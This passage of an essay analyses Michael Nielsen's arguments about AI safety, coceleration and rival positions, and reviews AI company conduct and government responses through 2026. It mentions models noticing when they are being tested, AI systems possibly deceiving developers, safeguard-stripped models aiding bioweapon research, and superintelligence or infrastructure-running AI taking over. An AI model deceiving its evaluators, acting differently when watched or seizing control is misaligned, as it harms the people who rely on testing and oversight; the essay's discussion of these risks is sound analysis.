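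He also argues that one more person would do the most good working on kinds of safety that lack market demand, because companies will always pay for the rest. He thinks people should ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens other parts of society. He admits that he struggles with this, because work on defenses outside those companies increasingly relies on AI and so brings AI companies more business.

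These replies answer the complaint that Nielsen wants uncontrolled machines, and they are sensible career advice. But they fit badly with his fear that alignment researchers have made extinction more likely. If a company would have filled the job anyway, the person who takes it adds little safety but also little danger. Christiano reasons the same way when he says that RLHF would have been developed without him. Nielsen treats researchers as replaceable when he counts the good they do, but not when he counts the harm. He would be consistent if he meant the field as a whole, but then each researcher would bear much less of the blame. He also doesn't answer Christiano's point that a delay now could lead to a more sudden jump later.

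### If one system dominates

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, raised a different objection. If a single ASI ends up dominating the world, he argued, what happens to everyone will depend on that system's objectives, so alignment really is the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment is still a subsidiary goal, and that the market will probably always supply it well. He thinks alignment work has so far brought a dominant ASI closer in time but made it less likely that any one system will dominate, and he admits that the issue is very complicated.

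The claim about supply is the weak point in this reply. A company has good reason to pay for a chatbot that pleases its customers, but much less reason to pay for strong evidence that a far more capable system isn't deceiving it, especially if gathering that evidence would delay a release. Research to produce such evidence is technical alignment, but it is also non-market safety, so by Nielsen's own rule more people should be doing it.

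In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, mainly because it wasn't capable enough. This argument will weaken as models become more capable, and companies will then need good evidence that their models are aligned. METR also found that GPT-5 sometimes detected that it was being tested, which makes such evidence harder to gather.

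In an online discussion of Nielsen's talk, one reader objected that outside defenses only delay the danger, whereas an aligned ASI could protect people better than any human institution and give them a lasting solution. Another replied that such a system would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would fight it. A third suggested instructing the ASI to leave institutions alone and step in only to prevent a disaster. All of this assumes that the aligned ASI stays ahead of every rival, but Nielsen expects many systems, serving people who want different things.

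Someone else suggested that careful developers could build an ASI that declines to develop any technology too dangerous for human institutions to handle. Scientists have often seen such dangers early. They thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and they have already warned about mirror bacteria, organisms no one has yet made, whose mirror-image molecules immune systems might not recognize. But experts also miss dangers, as they did with the Castle Bravo nuclear test. And an ASI that declines to develop a dangerous technology doesn't stop a competitor's ASI from developing it.

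The same reader pointed out that AI might not need a new weapon to destroy humanity. If people put AI systems in charge of robots and infrastructure, the systems could one day act together to cut off basic necessities. Nielsen regards loss of control as a special case of too much destructive power. He concedes that the first ASI will probably be too expensive to count as a recipe for ruin, though he expects cheap ones to follow. He answers this objection least well. If the threat comes from machines that already run the power grid and the food supply, aligning them is the main protection, and screening DNA orders would not help.

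### How long a lead lasts

Several of these replies depend on how long a careful developer could stay ahead, and that lead can be short. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and coding.

A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. So if one company holds back a dangerous ability, the world may get only a few extra months to prepare. That supports Nielsen's claim that know-how spreads, though one case isn't enough to show how long a typical lead lasts.

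A short lead could matter more if AI greatly speeds up research. And DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, so the case shows that rich organizations can catch up quickly. It doesn't show that a small group could train such a model, though a small group with enough hardware can run one that somebody else trained.

### A test for companies

Nielsen has considered joining an AI company. He thought he might have a duty to help if AI is going to supply most of the world's new ideas, including ideas about safety. The work would have been enjoyable and lucrative, and he writes that he "desperately wanted" to reach this conclusion and briefly half-convinced himself. But he didn't know how to tell a company that was serious about non-market safety from one that was only pretending to be.

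Nielsen wanted to see a company already making genuine and sufficient sacrifices for non-market safety, including giving up some growth. In December 2024 he wasn't optimistic that any leading company would meet this standard. OpenAI had promised to be open, to be nonprofit and to answer to a board that put humanity above profit, and in his view it had kept none of these promises. Anthropic had said it would focus on research and not on products that drive the market, and he thought it had broken that promise too. He decided not to join such a company, and he advised others to stay away unless the company was making major sacrifices. In February 2026 he still had little confidence in either company's path, though he wondered whether working toward ASI might be the only way to help create a good future.

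The test is hard to apply because he doesn't define "sufficient" and because a costly decision can also be good publicity. Still, the companies have done enough since then for a rough comparison.

OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business but dropped the idea in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the structure it adopted that October, the nonprofit appoints the company's board and owns about a quarter of the shares, but investors' profits are no longer capped. Nonprofit control has therefore survived in a weaker form. In April 2025 OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That July it postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, then released it in August.

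In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Both companies made a small but real sacrifice by inviting this kind of criticism from a rival.

In May 2025, Anthropic kept a commitment by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. In February 2026, it dropped a more important promise, to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The same month, it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the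 government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and gave selected organizations access so they could repair their software first.

In February 2025, Google revised its principles to remove a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The next month it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't publish a safety report for the model until weeks later.

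Anthropic comes closest to passing Nielsen's test, because it lost government business and gave up sales of a new model. But it abandoned the promise that would have required the largest sacrifice. OpenAI has made smaller sacrifices, at least one of them under legal pressure, and Google has done less than either. All three have published frameworks describing the safeguards they plan to apply to more dangerous models, but promises about the future don't count under Nielsen's test. None of the three has shown that it would permanently give up a profitable system, which would be the most important sacrifice if Nielsen is right about recipes for ruin.

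## Speeding up, slowing down, or developing safety alongside

If AI companies won't give up profitable systems on their own, someone else may have to decide how fast AI should advance. Nielsen describes a public argument between "accels", who want to speed up work on ASI, and "decels", who want to slow or stop it. He admits these are caricatures of fast-changing movements. He also accuses both sides of a lack of imagination, because accels won't worry until they are shown a concrete path to doom and decels won't relax until they are shown one to safety.

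The best-known statements of the rival positions were not written in reply to Nielsen's 2024 essay, and he has answered most fully the objections to his 2025 talk on alignment. Most of the disagreement therefore has to be inferred by comparing what each person wants.

### Four positions

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for developing technology faster. He believes that everything good comes from growth, and that only technology can keep growth going, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He thinks more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology caused. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so slowing it down will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

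A few months earlier, Andreessen had called the fear of AI a moral panic in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for his firm a16z. In a moral panic, he argued, people inflate a reasonable concern until they can no longer deal with serious problems. SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) covered his argument that new technologies regularly set off such panics. He also compared AI's critics to the supporters of Prohibition, both the "Baptists" who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and the "bootleggers" who stood to profit from the ban.

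Past false alarms are weak evidence against the alarm about AI, because some alarms, such as the one about CFCs, were right, and nobody would be left to record a correct alarm about extinction. The argument about delay is stronger, but it counts only the deaths that delay would cause and leaves out those that AI might cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying AI for a year would cause 10 million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Andreessen can ignore this calculation only if he is confident that the danger is close to zero.

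Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence everywhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training and can't choose the goals these systems end up with. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect, no matter who built it. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision, and that governments should be willing to destroy illegal data centers by force. They also hope a halt would give people time to make humans more intelligent. Nielsen doubts that this would be enough, because more intelligent people would also be more powerful and might find recipes for ruin themselves.

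Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and he prefers those that work without a central authority. He argues that places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped small communities govern themselves. In January 2025 he conceded that d/acc might be too slow if ASI came soon. As an emergency measure, he suggested hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, though these would require the kind of central control that d/acc was meant to avoid.

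### What coceleration adds

Nielsen lists both Andreessen and Buterin among the people whose conversation influenced his essay, but his views are much closer to Buterin's. Andreessen writes that "Love doesn't scale", and that economies must therefore run on money or force. Nielsen answers in a footnote that the spread of friendliness and cooperation makes Andreessen's other hopes possible.

Nielsen proposes coceleration, which means developing safety and capabilities together, provided safety stays sufficient. Its supporters agree with decels that things will probably go very badly without an enormous effort. They agree with accels that ASI could do great good, and they worry that excessive caution or tyranny could do harm.

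Nielsen presents coceleration as a verb form of differential technological development, but its condition is stricter. Differential development is about relative speed. Suppose that on an imaginary scale danger rises from 100 to 150 while protection rises from 10 to 20. A supporter of differential development could be satisfied, because protection has doubled while danger has grown by only half. But the gap between them has widened from 90 to 130, so a cocelerationist should object.

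Taken literally, the condition also requires capabilities work to pause whenever safety falls short. Nielsen believes society supplies too little non-market safety, so coceleration seems to require a pause now. He doesn't draw that conclusion in the essay, though his later advice to work on a pause or slowdown fits it.

Nobody could apply the rule as it stands, because Nielsen doesn't explain how to measure safety, how much is enough or who decides. He also thinks a system can look harmless while containing terrible hidden dangers, so people might find out too late that their protection was inadequate. He comes closest to proposing a mechanism when he suggests that progress on governance could set the timetable for the market. A regulator could try this by requiring particular protections before each increase in capability, but it would still have to choose the thresholds and bind every serious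 competitor. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training partly because its rivals had made no such promise.

### What kind of optimism each one holds

The philosopher John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. A small improvement isn't enough, since a mostly bad world would still be mostly bad if everyone got an extra ice cream each week. In the strongest version of the view, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and technology alone is sufficient. In the weakest, good may prevail by a small margin, and technology is important but not sufficient.

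Andreessen is close to the strong version of techno-optimism, since he expects markets and technology to drive an endless upward spiral. Danaher thinks strong forms are indefensible because nobody can predict technology far ahead and markets select profitable ideas, which don't always do good. Buterin's optimism is more moderate because it depends on people choosing the right technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to place because Danaher writes about technology as a whole, and someone can expect disaster from one invention while welcoming most others.

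Nielsen's view closely resembles the modest optimism that Danaher defends. Danaher argues that technology may help good prevail, that the outcome depends partly on collective human effort, and that people are more likely to try if they believe this, so they should believe it and act on it. Nielsen similarly objects to asking for someone's "probability of doom" because he thinks the figure encourages fatalism about outcomes people can still change.

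Danaher's evidence for the third claim concerns individuals, including studies in which people with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence their health. Generalizing from patients to a civilization is a large step, as Danaher recognizes when he adds that people would also have to build institutions. The patients also differ from Nielsen's foolish optimist, who ignores the illness. Optimism may have helped them partly by leading them to take better care of themselves.

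### Two futures

Nielsen sees two broad choices for humanity. One is the *posthuman world*, where people live alongside many new kinds of mind, which gradually take over much of the work of keeping everyone safe. He imagines an end to hunger and aging, new forms of consciousness, and programmable matter. To show how much room there is, he notes that the sun puts out more than ten trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. He hopes for "a loving plurality of posthumanities" that still includes human beings, and believes the transition will happen this century unless progress slows dramatically.

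In the *precautionary world*, humanity slows down radically and limits dangerous technologies such as ASI, synthetic biology, and nuclear weapons, while trying to preserve freedom and abundance. Nielsen suspects that many people who now want only to pause ASI will come to favor this world, because other technologies will eventually frighten them too. He thinks China could decide that slowing down on ASI is in its own interest, as it did when it banned leaded petrol, so he rejects the common objection that China would never slow down.

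Nielsen at first favored the precautionary world over the posthuman one, but came to think both were dangerous. He compares humanity to a motorcyclist approaching a chasm, who should normally brake but may do better to jump if the bike is going too fast. He would choose the posthuman world if he trusted the organizations building it to put non-market safety first, but he doesn't trust them to. For now he avoids the choice by working on projects that would help in either world.

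This is reasonable for one researcher, but a government deciding whether to permit a larger model can't always find an action that suits both futures. Nielsen also admits that he says far less about the precautionary world, and calls this "a significant shortcoming". He leaves open how such a world would enforce its limits, and whether it would stagnate and then collapse. He thinks the best starting point is probably the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. Yudkowsky and Soares have gone further by proposing a treaty, though their proposals are mainly about preventing ASI, not how people would live afterwards.

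Nielsen thinks that what people imagine affects which future they get. He calls an imagined future object, such as a city on Mars or a space elevator, a *hyper-entity*. Some people believe in a hyper-entity so strongly that they organize their lives around it. He has met hundreds of people at parties in San Francisco who have done this with human-level AI. He calls shared belief the field's most valuable accelerant, and suggests that AI development would slow considerably if AI became as unpopular as the Vietnam War.

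Many hyper-entities began in papers without data, such as Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence. Scientists often dismiss such work as speculation, so Nielsen proposes a Vision Prize for beneficial ideas about the future. He also considers an anti-prize named after Thomas Midgley, who developed both leaded petrol and CFCs. The Vision Prize might produce better goals than ASI, but it would do little to restrain companies that have already chosen ASI as their goal.

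### Do recipes for ruin await discovery?

Much of the disagreement is about whether recipes for ruin exist and whether an ASI would find them. In 2026 Nielsen called their discovery "very likely", but he separated the two questions more carefully in his 2023 notes. An ASI could speed up science enormously and still know only a small part of what there is to know. It would also have to get some of the knowledge it needed from experiments, because even a perfect theory of physics couldn't tell it how the human body happened to evolve.

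Nielsen calls the three obstacles to proof he listed in 2023 *persuasion paradoxes*. A detailed account of a route to extinction would help someone follow it, a good enough warning could prevent what it predicts, and a route that a human can describe doesn't take a superhuman mind to discover. He once heard an AI investor complain that pessimists never describe the disaster convincingly, and he thinks people should be glad of that. To show how a warning can prevent a disaster, he imagines someone in the early 1940s proving that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, which would have made governments much less likely to build them.

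These paradoxes also hinder skeptics, who can't refute a scenario that nobody will describe. Nielsen contrasts this with time dilation in physics, which seemed absurd to him as a teenager until the evidence forced him to accept it. With ASI, he says, people mostly keep their first intuition or adopt their friends'. He thinks those intuitions come largely from professional training.

This makes the belief hard to test, because if believers can't reveal their best evidence and doubters lack the right training, almost nothing a doubter says will count against it. Training can also mislead. A physicist may have a good sense of how much energy matter contains but underestimate how hard it is to get the materials. The weapons designer Ted Taylor once remarked that there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb, and Nielsen reports that this prompted at least two people to produce plausible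 designs. But building a bomb also requires fissile material, which governments still control fairly well.

Only an actual discovery could prove Nielsen right, and repeated failure to make one wouldn't prove him wrong, but scientists can still test particular candidates. In 1946, for example, physicists correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the nitrogen in the air. Some people dismiss Vonnegut's ice-nine, arguing that a crystal of it would already have formed by chance in the oceans. Nielsen replies that this makes an accident unlikely but doesn't rule out a designed crystal. Trusted specialists could examine such candidates in private, which would largely avoid the danger of publishing them. There would be less reason for fear if they kept ruling candidates out for reasons that applied widely, and more if several came close to working.

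### Will AI help attackers more than defenders?

Nielsen doubts that AI will help people defend against dangerous recipes, because institutions often respond to discoveries more slowly than technology can produce them. He also thinks attackers can easily remove the safeguards on AI models. In an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, the ordinary version of a language model usually refused malicious requests about the 1918 influenza virus, but a version with its restrictions removed gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus. Nielsen acknowledges that they could have found the information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly.

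Computer security now offers evidence on both sides. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both plan to adopt those standards by mid-2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

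Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had described a defensive use of AI in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). With a partner called Theorem, it had used its model Claude to write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof covers every case within its stated limits, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof. This work used to be so slow that verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

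A proof that a program has no memory errors doesn't make up for a weak cipher. Replacing the cipher means changing software and equipment all over the world, and an attacker needs only one system that hasn't changed. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an update also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Still, the companies reported the weaknesses instead of exploiting them, and replacements already existed. That is a success for defense, but it depended on who found the weaknesses first. Two companies found them independently, so a third may well do the same.

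Buterin's approach will look much stronger, at least for software, if most systems consistently switch well before someone hostile finds the same flaws. Biology is a harder case because nobody can update every human body the way they can update software.

Defenders also have less time if ASI arrives soon. In December 2024, Nielsen guessed that it was one to three decades away, which means between 2034 and 2054. He expected larger models to help but thought several more deep ideas would probably be necessary. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, November 2026). METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI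 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

None of this meets Nielsen's definition of ASI. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Still, progress since 2024 makes the early end of Nielsen's range, or an even earlier date, more plausible than when he wrote.

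### Can institutions keep pace?

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning about CFCs. A response that took as long, starting from Nielsen's essay, would come at the end of 2037, after the earliest date in his main range for ASI. Societies would therefore have to respond faster than they did in one of his favorite examples of success.

Governments can move quickly. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their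 internal controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The accord calls for outside auditors within about three months, which is faster than most regulation, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes expensive.

The European Union has binding rules on AI, but it has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, and separate rules for powerful general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, so the delay is only indirect evidence about how Europe would handle ASI. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect in less than five months. This fits Nielsen's view that societies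 act faster when they can see the harm and agree about it.

Meeting deadlines will show only that institutions can organize themselves. A company delaying a valuable model to fix a serious problem found by an auditor, even while a competitor went ahead, would be much better evidence for coceleration. If auditors report such problems and companies release the models anyway, the case for a binding halt will be stronger. The evidence would favor Andreessen's side if independent auditors with full access looked hard for serious dangers and kept finding none as the models became more capable.
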